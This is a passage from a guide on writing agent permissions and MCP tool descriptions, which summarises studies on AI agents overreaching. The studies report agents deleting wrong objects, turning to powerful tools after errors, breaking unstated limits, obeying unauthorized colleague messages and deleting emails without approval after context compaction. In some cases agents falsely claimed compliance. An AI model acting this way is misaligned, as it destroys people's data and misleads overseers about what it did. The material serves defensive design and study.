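The form of the label seemed to matter too. In a smaller test with 100 tasks and two small models, a rating of low, medium or high reduced early use of powerful tools by 16 points in one model and 23 in the other. A short plain-language note on the tool's effect made no clear difference. The descriptions already mentioned many of these effects, so the note may have added little, while a rating made the tools easy to compare. Randomly changing 30% of the labels reduced their benefit only slightly. A few mistakes by a developer may therefore do little harm, but the result also suggests that an agent will follow a wrong label.

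Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used powerful tools, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. In most tasks it tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. The benchmark counts stopping as a failure, but many principals would prefer it if the next step were an irreversible deletion.

### Annotations in MCP

MCP has a standard place for information of this kind. A server can attach annotations to each tool, which are mostly yes-or-no flags about its behaviour. The protocol's schema of November 2025 defines four such flags and their defaults:

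| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside things, as a web search does | True |

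The destructive and idempotent flags apply only to tools that are not read-only. The defaults are cautious, so a client should assume that a tool without annotations may destroy data.

As their names suggest, the annotations are only hints. The server's developer sets them, and the protocol doesn't check either annotations or descriptions, so both can be wrong for the same reasons. According to the schema, clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from a server they don't trust. A harness that skipped approval for every tool marked read-only would be trusting the developer to have marked the tools correctly.

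Even correct annotations can mislead. A deletion tool can be idempotent, because deleting the same backup twice has no more effect than deleting it once, but this doesn't make the first deletion safe. Annotations also apply to the whole tool. The shop's storage tool can list, upload and delete files, so its developer has to mark it as destructive, and the harness can't use the annotation to distinguish a call that only lists files from one that deletes them.

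It is also unclear whether annotations affect what agents do. Parkinson and colleagues found no study that had tested this. A harness doesn't have to show the annotations to the model, so a developer should also put any important warning in the description.

### Undocumented parameters and unsafe intent

Sometimes a tool accepts parameters that its documentation doesn't list. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues tested whether models guess such parameters. They designed six tools, five of which had risky hidden parameters. The documentation for a file tool, for example, left out `delete`, `recursive` and `sudo`. They gave each of 16 models four versions of a task for each tool, under two system prompts, for a total of 768 runs.

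The models used a risky hidden parameter in six runs (0.78%). This rate is low given that one of the system prompts encouraged the model to try its best even when the documented parameters were not enough. Still, leaving a dangerous parameter out of the documentation is poor protection, and the server should reject the parameter.

Alam and colleagues report a much higher figure for what they call unsafe intent, 65.95% of the runs. To measure it, they searched each model's written response for phrases such as "outside the sandbox", "admin access" and "all users". GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the responses with these phrases really claimed a privilege. The method agreed well with human labels on 100 responses.

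Alam and colleagues counted claims that models made, so this figure doesn't measure overreach, which is an action. No real system was connected to the tools, so the calls had no effect. In their main example, a model sends an ordinary call to run some code and writes that the code will run outside the sandbox, the closed-off area that protects the rest of the computer. A real server would have run it inside the sandbox. The model misinformed its user, which is a serious fault, but it did not exceed its permission.

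Users also often asked for the privileged action. In this example, the user asked the model to run the code outside the sandbox, and in another, to send a copy of a chat without the other person knowing. A model that repeats such a request as its plan is following the user, and whether it should depends on what the user may authorise. The code-running tool had the highest rate of alleged unsafe intent, at 100%, while a weather tool with no risky parameters had a rate of zero.

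Even the six cases of hidden parameters are not clear overreaches. In one, the user asked to delete all the log files in a folder. If a model guesses `delete=true`, it is using an undocumented parameter to do what the user asked.

### How well the studies connect descriptions to overreach

The case for better descriptions depends on a link between poor descriptions and out-of-bounds actions, and few of the studies measured such actions.

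| Study | What changed between runs | What the researchers measured | Did they count out-of-bounds actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Quality of the descriptions | Which tool the model chose | No |
| Hasan and colleagues | Content and length of the descriptions | Task success and number of steps | No |
| Yang and colleagues | The model and the instructions | Use of needlessly powerful tools | Yes, but with neutral descriptions |
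| Parkinson and colleagues | Labels in the descriptions, and the instructions | Use of needlessly powerful tools, and task success | Yes |
| Alam and colleagues | The request and the system prompt | Hidden parameters and claims of privilege | Only indirectly |

Parkinson and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they changed the descriptions and counted over-scope actions. But their labels were unusually helpful, with costs that separated ordinary tools from powerful ones in every task. They also used simulated tools and added information to descriptions that were already reasonably clear. None of the five studies repaired vague descriptions like the storage tool's and then counted how many fewer objects an agent wrongly deleted.

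It is uncertain how much overreach vague descriptions cause. The most dangerous ones are still worth repairing, because an agent that doesn't know a deletion is permanent can't take that into account. For a tool that can only read public data, repairing the description would mainly improve task success.

### Rewriting the storage tool

The storage tool's developer could keep the code and replace its six-word description with this one:

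> Lists, uploads or permanently deletes objects in any of the account's buckets, including production buckets.
>
> `operation`: `list` changes nothing. `upload` replaces any object already at the same path. `delete` is permanent, because the service keeps no copy.
>
> `path`: a single object, or everything in a folder if the path ends in `/`.
>
> Do not delete a folder without listing its contents first. The tool does not check whether anyone still needs an object.

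The description gives facts about the tool and leaves out what the agent may delete, because the developer can't know what each customer allows. Its last sentence makes clear that the tool won't catch a mistake. This text gives the shop's agent a much better reason to ask before it deletes a production backup, but the agent still can't tell whether "old test" in the manager's sentence describes the backups.

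The shop can replace a tool's description without waiting for the developer. Hasan and colleagues used a program in their experiments that replaced descriptions on their way to the model, without changing the server. A shop that does this has to recheck its descriptions after each update to the tool.

The other repair is to replace the tool with two narrower ones:

> `list_objects`: Lists the objects in one bucket, with the size, creation date and environment (test or production) of each. Changes nothing.

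> `delete_test_objects` permanently deletes test objects. The service keeps no copy. `paths` takes the exact path of each object, not folders or wildcards. If any path leads to a production object, the tool deletes nothing and returns an error. It does not check whether anyone still needs an object. You can find paths with `list_objects`.

| | Original tool | Better description | Two narrower tools |
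|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model tell that deletion is permanent? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can a mistaken call delete production backups? | Yes | Yes | No, if the code and the environment labels are correct |
| Can a rule based on the tool's name allow listing but ask before deletion? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the annotations separate listing from deletion? | No | No | Yes |
| What does the repair take? | – | Writing and testing the text | Writing and testing the text and new code |

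The better description works only if the model follows it, but the narrower tools protect the production backups either way. They also let the shop replace its allow rule for the whole storage tool with a rule that allows `list_objects` and one that has the harness require a person's approval before each call to `delete_test_objects`.

The narrower tools have drawbacks too. Someone has to write and maintain the code, and the shop needs another way to delete old production backups. The protection also depends on correct labels. If a colleague has stored a production backup in a test folder and the server treats everything there as test data, the tool will delete it.

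The shop must also take the original tool away from the agent. In ToolPrivBench, agents had both narrow and powerful tools, and many agents turned to a powerful one after an error. If the original tool were still available, the shop's agent might likewise turn to it after `delete_test_objects` rejected a path.

Even then, the agent could delete all 290 test objects in the buckets, including the 50 new test files that the manager's sentence doesn't mention. The developer could add an age limit to the tool, but only the manager can decide what the limit should be.

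## Writing permissions and deciding what to state first

Besides setting an age limit, the web shop's manager could use the permission to name the buckets, explain the purpose of the clean-up, warn that production data is irreplaceable or forbid particular commands. Two experiments from 2026 help with choosing among these additions, because both varied the amount of information in the text given to an agent while keeping the intended task the same.

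### Naming the target

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code, restarting a test server or silencing an alert. They based each family on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. They wrote a fully explicit instruction by hand for each family and derived 31 variants from it, for a total of 2,208 prompts.

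The variants differ along three axes.

| Axis | Levels | At one end | At the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 4 | The instruction states the action in full | The instruction drops the context and hints that the system is live |
| Target | 4 | The instruction names one unique object | A phrase such as "the old one" fits several objects |
| Blast radius | 2 | The action affects a contained, low-impact place | The same action affects a shared or production system |

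Ji and colleagues took the axes from a US government model of access control, which bases each decision on the requester, the action, the object and the environment. The requester never changed in their tests.

The agents worked in sealed containers, and nobody approved individual commands. After each run, a program compared the environment with its earlier state and answered three questions. Did the agent take the intended action on the intended object? Did it act on any other object? Did it go further than the task required, for example with a broader or more destructive command? The main measures follow from the answers:

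- The safe success rate is the share of runs with a yes to the first question and a no to the other two.
- The wrong-target rate is the share with a yes to the second question.
- The over-scope rate is the share with a yes to the third.
- The overstep rate is the share with a yes to the second, the third or both.

An agent that deletes the right branch and two others has exceeded its permissions, even though it would get full marks on a test of task completion.

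The table shows how the results changed from one end of each axis to the other. It covers only runs in which the agent acted, meaning those that ended in a safe success or an overstep.

| Axis | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from unique to vaguest | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent, from clearest to vaguest | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
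| Blast radius, from contained to shared | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

A vague target caused by far the most damage. It also did little to stop the agents, which acted in 70.9% of runs with a unique target and 59.5% of runs with the vaguest one. Ji and colleagues report that, in the logs, agents picked a plausible object from their surroundings and went ahead. A unique target was not enough by itself, though, since almost a third of the runs with one went too far. The 67.9% figure includes runs in which the intent was vague.

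The paper's abstract reports violations in 55.8–67.8% "of runs", but the body shows that these are percentages of only the runs with an action. Over all runs, the overstep rate ranged from 27.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code to 46.3% for DeepSeek V4 in OpenCode, an open-source harness. The other set-ups were Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode and Codex-5.1-mini in both OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and much stronger ones are now available, so the comparison between wordings is more useful than the rates.

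Agents acted about as often whatever the blast radius, in 65.5% of runs when the instruction placed the action somewhere contained and 64.0% when it placed the action on a shared or live system. The test compared only two levels, so it could have missed a weak effect, but the difference was small in all five set-ups. If the manager adds "Be careful, this is the live shop's storage", the agent may well do what it would have done anyway. Saying that production objects are out of bounds at least gives the agent a limit to follow.

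The over-scope rate also varied with the kind of object being changed. Where the safe action changed one self-contained thing, such as a ticket, a branch or a build file, the rate was between 14.4% and 37.6%, depending on the type of work. It rose to 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, though the infrastructure figure comes from only a few tasks. In these two categories, the agent has to edit a mechanism that many things share, such as a routing table or a retention policy, so an edit meant for one of them can change the others.

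The web shop has such a mechanism in its cloud storage. Cloud storage services often let a customer set a rule that deletes everything in a bucket after a certain number of days. An agent asked to free up space could set such a rule instead of deleting objects individually, and the rule would keep deleting backups long after the clean-up. A permission that names the right objects should therefore also exclude changes to the bucket's settings.

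### Stating the limits

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates ambiguous text from missing text. It adapts 48 tasks from two earlier benchmarks, including scheduling a meeting, reporting on sales and setting a folder's permissions. Each task has a full version and six weaker ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The context is the inputs and sources the agent needs, and the constraints are the limits on what it may do or open.

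They ran each version three times on every pairing of five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) with four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded if it was both complete and compliant. It was complete if the agent produced the required result by the required steps, and compliant if the agent broke none of the full version's constraints, including any it had not seen.

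| Version | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Agent asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

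When the goal was missing, 80% of runs ended with the task unfinished and no constraint broken, which is annoying but noticeable to the user. When the constraints were missing, the agents finished as often as with the full text but broke the constraints in almost every run. Someone who looked only at the finished work would not have noticed the violations.

It seems unfair to count the last row against the agent, because an agent can't misread a rule it never saw. Huang and colleagues also did more than remove a rule. In the full version of the scheduling task, the request bans access to protected profiles, and the descriptions of the tools that open them warn that they expose private data and are not needed. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warnings, and it also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". A careful human assistant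 would probably have opened the profile too. By the standard used for overreach so far, many of these runs were within the permission the agent had received, so the 4.7% does not measure how often agents disobey.

It does show that agents rarely keep to a limit that the writer intended but didn't write down, and that the finished result doesn't show this. With GLM-5.3 in Codex, both kinds of restricted tool were available in every version of 33 tasks. The agent exposed sensitive data in none of the 99 runs with the full text, in 56 with ambiguous constraints and in 98 with missing ones. The full text kept the agent from using tools that were always available. The experiment can't separate the effect of the ban from that of the warnings in the tool descriptions, since both changed together.

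The row for ambiguous constraints is closer to the manager's problem because the agents did receive a rule. In the scheduling task, the rule prohibited retrieving "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", while the tool's description presented the profile as a normal part of submitting the result. Agents complied in fewer than half of the runs with ambiguous constraints.

Asking would help less with constraints than with goals. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, but they estimated what answers could have achieved. Whenever an agent asked, they replaced the run's result with the average of the same model and harness on the full version:

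*estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F*

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate on the three full runs. If the agent asked but the run failed, and its pairing succeeded in two of the three full runs, the run counts as 0.67. Averaged over all runs, success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% with missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% with missing constraints and from 33.7% to 36.8% with ambiguous ones. Even these gains are optimistic, since the method assumes the agent gets a complete answer and ignores anything it did wrong before it asked. An agent may alert a writer to a forgotten goal but is very unlikely to do so for a forgotten limit.

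The results of UnderSpecBench and AM-Bench seem to conflict about context. A vague target was the most dangerous fault in UnderSpecBench, while agents in AM-Bench still complied in 91.9% of runs with missing context. Much of this difference may come from the scoring. AM-Bench counts a violation only when the agent does something the full text forbids, and choosing the wrong source usually just leaves the task incomplete. UnderSpecBench counts every action on the wrong object, so its scoring is the better match for a permission to delete things.

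### An order for writing

Huang and colleagues advise users to state the constraints first, then the result they want, then the inputs, but they did not test this order. In a permission to change or delete things, naming the objects sets the most important constraint, so the order proposed below starts with the objects. It is based on both experiments but is also untested.

1. Name the object in a way the agent can check, such as a path, a label or a creation date. UnderSpecBench suggests that this prevents the most mistakes for the least effort.
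2. Name the allowed action with a verb that has only one effect. "Permanently delete" is better than "clean up". If the agent could reach the same result through a shared setting, exclude that method.
3. Name the environment, and write it as a boundary. "Only objects labelled test" gives the agent something to compare an object with, which a warning about production does not.
4. Give the stopping point. This covers both the end of the task, such as an amount of space, and the date on which the permission expires.
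5. Give a rule for anything the text doesn't mention. The rule can treat reading and changing differently, so that the agent may look at everything but change only what the permission covers.

The order shows what to settle first when time is short. Where each sentence goes in the file may matter much less. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, moved one simple rule between the top and the bottom of a 250-line instruction file and found no detectable difference in how often Claude Code followed it, although the data could not rule one out.

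### Fixed sentence patterns

Engineers have long used fixed patterns to stop writers from leaving things out. In *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)* (2009), Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues described one such method, which they had developed at Rolls-Royce for aircraft engine control systems. Every requirement has the same order: any preconditions, any trigger, "the", the name of the system, "shall" and the response. This form has five variants, shown here with examples for the shop's agent.

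| Use | Keyword | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies | None | The agent shall delete objects only by their exact path. |
| An event happens | When | When the agent finishes a clean-up, it shall list what it deleted. |
| Something goes wrong | If, then | If an object has no environment label, then the agent shall leave it in place. |
| A state lasts for a time | While | While a restore is running, the agent shall not delete anything. |
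| Only some systems have a feature | Where | Where a bucket has a retention rule, the agent shall not change it. |

The patterns make the writer separate the conditions from the action and say who acts. Mavin and colleagues used them to rewrite part of a European regulation for aircraft engines. The 36 original requirements became 47, but their average length fell from 36.9 words to 25.6, so the whole text shrank slightly. By their own count, complexity, duplication and three other problems disappeared. Ambiguity and vagueness decreased but remained.

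They remained because a sentence can fit an EARS pattern and still be as vague as the manager's, as in "When a backup is no longer needed, the agent shall delete it." EARS also has no pattern for "may", the main word in a permission.

Internet standards give fixed meanings to words that state requirements and permissions. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines MUST as an absolute requirement and MUST NOT as an absolute prohibition. SHOULD means that the reader may ignore the instruction for a valid reason in particular circumstances, after weighing the consequences. MAY means that something is optional. This document left people unsure about lowercase "must" and "should", so *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) specifies that the words have these meanings only in capitals.

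Under these definitions, "You SHOULD NOT delete production backups" leaves the decision to the agent, so the manager needs to write MUST NOT to forbid it. MAY only marks an option, so "You MAY delete old test files" does not settle whether the agent may delete anything else, and the manager needs a separate sentence for that. Bradner also advises authors to use the keywords sparingly and to explain what could go wrong if someone ignores them, since most readers lack the experience behind the text, and an agent certainly lacks the manager's.

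Bradner's keywords alone seem to do little for agents. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) used them to rewrite business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods, and the success rate of DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 60.8% to 82.6% on average across 12 types of procedure. In early experiments, however, inserting only the keywords made a negligible difference. The rewrite that raised the success rate also named the exact tool and parameters for each step, gave thresholds for decisions and covered edge cases. Part of the gain arose because the agent more often reached the right answer while skipping the prescribed tools. Counting only runs in which it used at least half of those tools, success rose from 60.6% to 78.4%.

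The form of the sentence can also matter. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested one rule in four wordings, adding it to the instruction files of real software projects. The rule was to put a marker comment in every function the agent added or changed. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent marked every such function, with runs averaged within each task.

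| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment …" | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 |
| "If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment …" | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment …" | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, hardly ever followed the rule in any wording. The other three followed the conditional version less often than either the direct version or the one with a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent overlooks a conditional rule more easily because it first has to judge whether the condition applies. This is a reason to be careful with the EARS keywords "when" and "if". They suit real conditions, but "If you delete an object, use its exact path" is better written as "Delete objects only by their exact path".

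The poor result for "never" is weak evidence about how agents treat a plain ban such as "Never delete production backups", because the tested sentence phrased a duty to add something as a ban with an exception. The experiment also used only one harmless rule, with one sentence for each style.

### The permission and the request, rewritten

The manager's original sentence was "You may clean up old test files and backups that are no longer needed". This version follows the proposed order and assumes that the shop has adopted the two narrower tools from the previous section:

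> This permission is from the operations manager and ends on 31 March 2027.
>
> You MAY permanently delete an object (a file or a backup) if it meets all three conditions:
>
> - `list_objects` gives its environment as "test".
> - Its creation date is more than 90 days before the day you delete it.
> - It is not in a folder named `keep`, where the developers put test objects they still need.
>
> Stop deleting once you have freed the amount of space requested.
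>
> You MUST NOT change anything else in storage. This rules out deleting production backups of any age and changing a bucket's settings. The storage service keeps no copies, so nobody can undo a deletion.
>
> You MAY list the contents of any bucket.
>
> A request from a colleague cannot widen this permission. If you are unsure whether it covers an object, leave the object in place and name it in your report.

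The colleague's request, "Free up some space before Monday", becomes:

> Free 50 GB in the storage buckets by 18:00 on Friday, 11 December. Delete the oldest permitted objects first. If there is not enough to delete, tell me how much you freed.

The word "some" ranked last among the defects, but it is worth replacing now because the permission requires the agent to stop at the amount requested. The Friday deadline means people are still at work if something breaks.

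The original sentence had twelve readings, and the rewrite leaves one.

| Source of the readings | Before | After | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "old" and "test" describe | 3 | 1 | Both conditions apply to files and backups |
| What "no longer needed" limits | 2 | 1 | The `keep` condition applies to files and backups |
| What "clean up" means | 2 | 1 | "Permanently delete" |
| All combinations | 12 | 1 | |

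If the shop counts anything over 90 days as old, the new text covers at most 240 of the 325 objects, namely the 200 old test files and the 40 old test backups. It excludes all 35 production backups and the 50 new test files that the original didn't mention. It also settles the two questions that grammar could not, because the manager has chosen the age limit and the developers decide what is still needed by moving it to a `keep` folder.

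The conditions are in a list because a more natural sentence, "You may delete test files and test backups that are more than 90 days old", would bring back one of the old problems, that the age limit could describe only the backups. The new text also has small gaps. An object in a subfolder of `keep` is presumably safe, but a strict reader could disagree. The manager can look for more gaps with the last question on the reviewers' checklist, by asking two people to list the objects the agent may delete.

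### The case against longer permissions

The permission has grown from 14 words to about 150, and it still can't cover everything. Suppose the live database fails and the newest production backup turns out to be damaged. The only intact copy of the customer records is a four-month-old test backup that nobody has moved to `keep`, and it meets all three conditions for deletion. The manager could add a fourth condition, but the next surprise will be different. Similarly, Mavin and colleagues' patterns appeared to have eliminated omissions, but the team had no evidence that it had found every missing requirement. The sentence explaining that nobody can undo a deletion may be more useful here than another condition, because it gives the agent a reason to stop in a situation the manager never imagined.

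Longer texts also give rules more chances to conflict, with each other or with a request. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of agents working under lengthy standing policies, identifies a recurring failure in which the agent follows an authoritative-sounding message instead of the policy that determines whether it may obey that message. The message can come from an attacker or from someone who simply lacks the authority the policy requires, such as a colleague who writes "The old production backups can go too". The rewritten permission therefore states that a colleague can't widen it. In another pattern, the agent runs the required check and then ignores the result. In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently claiming it had followed the handbook, so the shop should compare the agent's report with the storage service's log.

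On the other hand, length by itself may do little harm. McMillan varied the size of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines and, in some runs, added a second file that contradicted the rule. Across 1,650 sessions, neither change made a detectable difference, and the data favoured no effect for both. Within a session, however, the odds that the agent followed the rule fell by about 5.6% on average with each further function it wrote, though the decline was uneven.

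McMillan's rule, like Tsuchida and colleagues', asked the agent to add a comment. Agents may respond differently to bans. Gamage (2026) found in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that one model, Mistral Large 3, complied with prohibitions 73% of the time at the fifth turn of a conversation and 33% at the sixteenth. It always followed instructions that required an action. A shop that checks only whether its agent still writes its reports could therefore miss that the agent has stopped obeying the ban on deletions. Repeating the prohibitions early enough restored compliance.

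The harness can also drop a rule when it summarises a long conversation, as Summer Yue believed had happened to hers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated her OpenClaw incident with a gpt-oss-120b agent. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, which supports Yue's explanation but also shows that the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was in context.

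In their wider tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Wording helped a little. One summarising program kept an instruction in 9.1% of cases as originally written, 18.5% with "For the rest of this session" added, 22.0% with "This is an important constraint" and 24.1% with both. Storing the instructions in a separate list and adding it to each summary kept over 90% of them. The manager's permission is safer than Yue's instruction was if the harness supplies the system prompt again after each summary. Limits that a colleague types into the conversation do not have that protection, so any lasting ones belong in the permission.

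Finally, strict permissions can block useful work. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a tension between conservative policies, which reduce risk but make agents less usable, and permissive ones, which do the opposite. In AM-Bench, agents completed about as many tasks with the full constraints (77.0%) as without them (77.5%), but none of those tasks required anything the constraints ruled out. The shop's task may require something its permissions rule out. If the permitted test objects add up to only 20 GB, the agent will stop short, and the colleague will have to ask the manager for permission to delete more. That takes the manager a few minutes, whereas a production backup that the agent deletes to make up the difference can't be recovered.

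The manager can use the rule for ranking defects to decide whether to add each further sentence. Under that rule, the text should include the 90-day limit but not a list of approved file formats.

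## Deciding when the agent should ask

The rewritten permission tells the shop's agent to leave an object in place if it is unsure whether the permission covers it. That is safe, but an agent with many doubts would free very little space. At each doubtful step, it has four options:

- act on the reading it considers most likely
- inspect further, for example by looking up an object's label or date
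- ask someone who can settle the matter
- stop, leave the object alone and report it

The agent should inspect first when doing so takes little effort and changes nothing. But inspection can't show what the manager wanted, so the agent will still need to ask a person about some doubts.

### A rule for asking

The agent should ask before acting when

*p × L × q > c*

Here, *p* is the chance that the agent's chosen reading is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, *q* is the chance that an answer prevents that loss, and *c* is the loss caused by asking.

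An agent that acts at once has an expected loss of *p × L*, where *p* is the probability of a loss of size *L*. Asking first adds a loss of *c*, but the answer prevents the original loss with probability *q*, so the expected loss becomes *c + p × L × (1 − q)*. Asking therefore has the lower expected loss when *c* is less than *p × L × q*.

Suppose the agent still had the manager's original sentence and was 95% sure that it covered old production backups, so *p* is 0.05. Losing the backups would cost the shop $10,000, an answer would prevent the loss nine times out of ten, and the manager's time to reply is worth $5. Then *p × L × q* is 0.05 × $10,000 × 0.9 = $450, far more than $5, so the agent should ask.

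Now suppose the storage service kept deleted objects for a month. A mistake would cost only the $20 to restore them, and 0.05 × 20 × 0.9 = 0.9. This is less than 5, so the agent should go ahead.

The rule compares asking with acting but ignores stopping. If leaving the backups in place would cost the shop another $30 in storage fees, the expected costs are roughly these:

| Option | Permanent deletion | Deletion that can be undone |
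|---|---|---|
| Act | $500 | $1 |
| Ask | $55 | $5.10 |
| Stop | $30 | $30 |

For the permanent deletion, stopping does even less harm on average than asking, because the answer fails to catch one mistake in ten. If the storage were full and customers' orders were failing, stopping would do much more harm and the agent should ask. The choice also depends on who is available to answer. The colleague who wants the space may not know which backups the shop needs, in which case *q*, the chance that the answer catches a mistake, is close to zero and the agent has to choose between acting and stopping.

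The disruption and delay caused by asking also vary. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their tasks. If the manager has gone home, the agent has to wait until morning for an answer. An agent can reduce both disruption and delay by listing the buckets first and asking about 30 backups once instead of 30 times.

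### Why the chance of being wrong is hard to estimate

In advance, the manager can roughly estimate the loss and the burden of asking. The agent usually has to estimate the chance that a reading is wrong, but an agent that sees only one reading does not know it is guessing. It would put *p* near zero, so under the rule it would act however large the loss. The engineers who assumed that "water level" meant the lowest level made the same mistake. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked about missing targets more often than about vague intent.

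Simply telling a model to ask when necessary is unreliable. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Value of Information* and found that it did worse than more structured methods. They attribute this to the model's confidence, which is often poorly calibrated. For example, a model that reports 80% confidence may be right much less often than that.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily help an agent decide when to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, the model asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers improved little. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the question as it had understood it.

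A rough estimate of *p* is often enough. By the same rule, asking is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c ÷ (L × q)*. This threshold is about 1 in 1,800 for the permanent deletion and 28% for the reversible one. Hardly any agent could be sure enough of an ambiguous sentence to put *p* below the first threshold. The manager can therefore decide by type of action, and require the agent to ask before any permanent deletion that the permission does not clearly cover.

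### Estimating what an answer is worth

Dong and colleagues' own method has the model estimate each part of the decision:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers and how likely they are.
3. For each answer, it revises the probabilities and finds the action with the highest expected value.
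4. It averages these values over the possible answers and subtracts the value of acting now. The difference is the value of information, which is $450 in the backup example.
5. It subtracts the cost of asking, and asks the best question if the result is positive. Otherwise it acts.

The experiments tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. One test combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing an illness, worth 10. When each question lost the model 0.01 points, the method scored 14.14 in one set-up. The best version of a simpler rule, which keeps asking until the model reaches a set level of confidence, scored 11.49.

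The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, with a 0.20-point penalty per question, Gemini scored −0.96 using the method and would have scored 0 by never asking. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for illnesses, where mistakes were more serious, than for animals. The agent chose from fixed sets of actions and questions, which a real agent doesn't have.

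Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also consider that the user may correct the agent after it acts. In their tests with simulated users, an agent that could expect corrections asked fewer questions, because a correction often supplies the same information as an answer. On household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, their method satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. For the shop, a correction is useful only while the deletion can still be undone.

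Some methods value a question by how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the user's goal, which is called information gain. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used it to train a "clarifier", a small model that asks questions on an agent's behalf. During training, the clarifier received this reward:

*reward = [log P(goal, given the conversation, question and answer) − log P(goal, given the conversation)] ÷ length of the goal*

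*P* is the probability that the clarifier assigns to the text of the user's true goal. The reward is positive if the answer raises *P*, zero if the clarifier asks nothing, and negative if the exchange lowers *P*. The simulated user gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions, so the clarifier could not earn a reward by asking a generic question.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B as a clarifier on 500 retail customer service records. They tested it with five agents on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The average success rate rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with it, and it asked 1.2 questions per task. Qwen3-8B, a larger model without this training, asked 2.6 questions per task, and success was 23.0%, slightly lower than with no clarifier. Success was highest when the researchers set a moderate limit on the number of questions. They suggest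 that unnecessary questions fill the context with distracting text.

Information gain doesn't account for the stakes, which is a serious weakness for permissions. Asking which bucket to clean first could reduce uncertainty as much as asking whether production backups are included. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4-mini, two methods based on uncertainty alone came close to their method in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Deng and colleagues' clarifier steps in only after a tool call has returned its result, which is fine for a failed search but too late to prevent a deletion.

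### Finding the other readings before the call runs

Goal-state inference makes the agent settle the goal before it sees any tools that could act on it. *GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) starts from an existing filter that shows a model only the next tool it needs to reach a goal. The filter selects that tool using a list of what each tool requires and produces. But it must be given the goal, and "take care of this email" could mean summarising, answering, archiving or deleting it.

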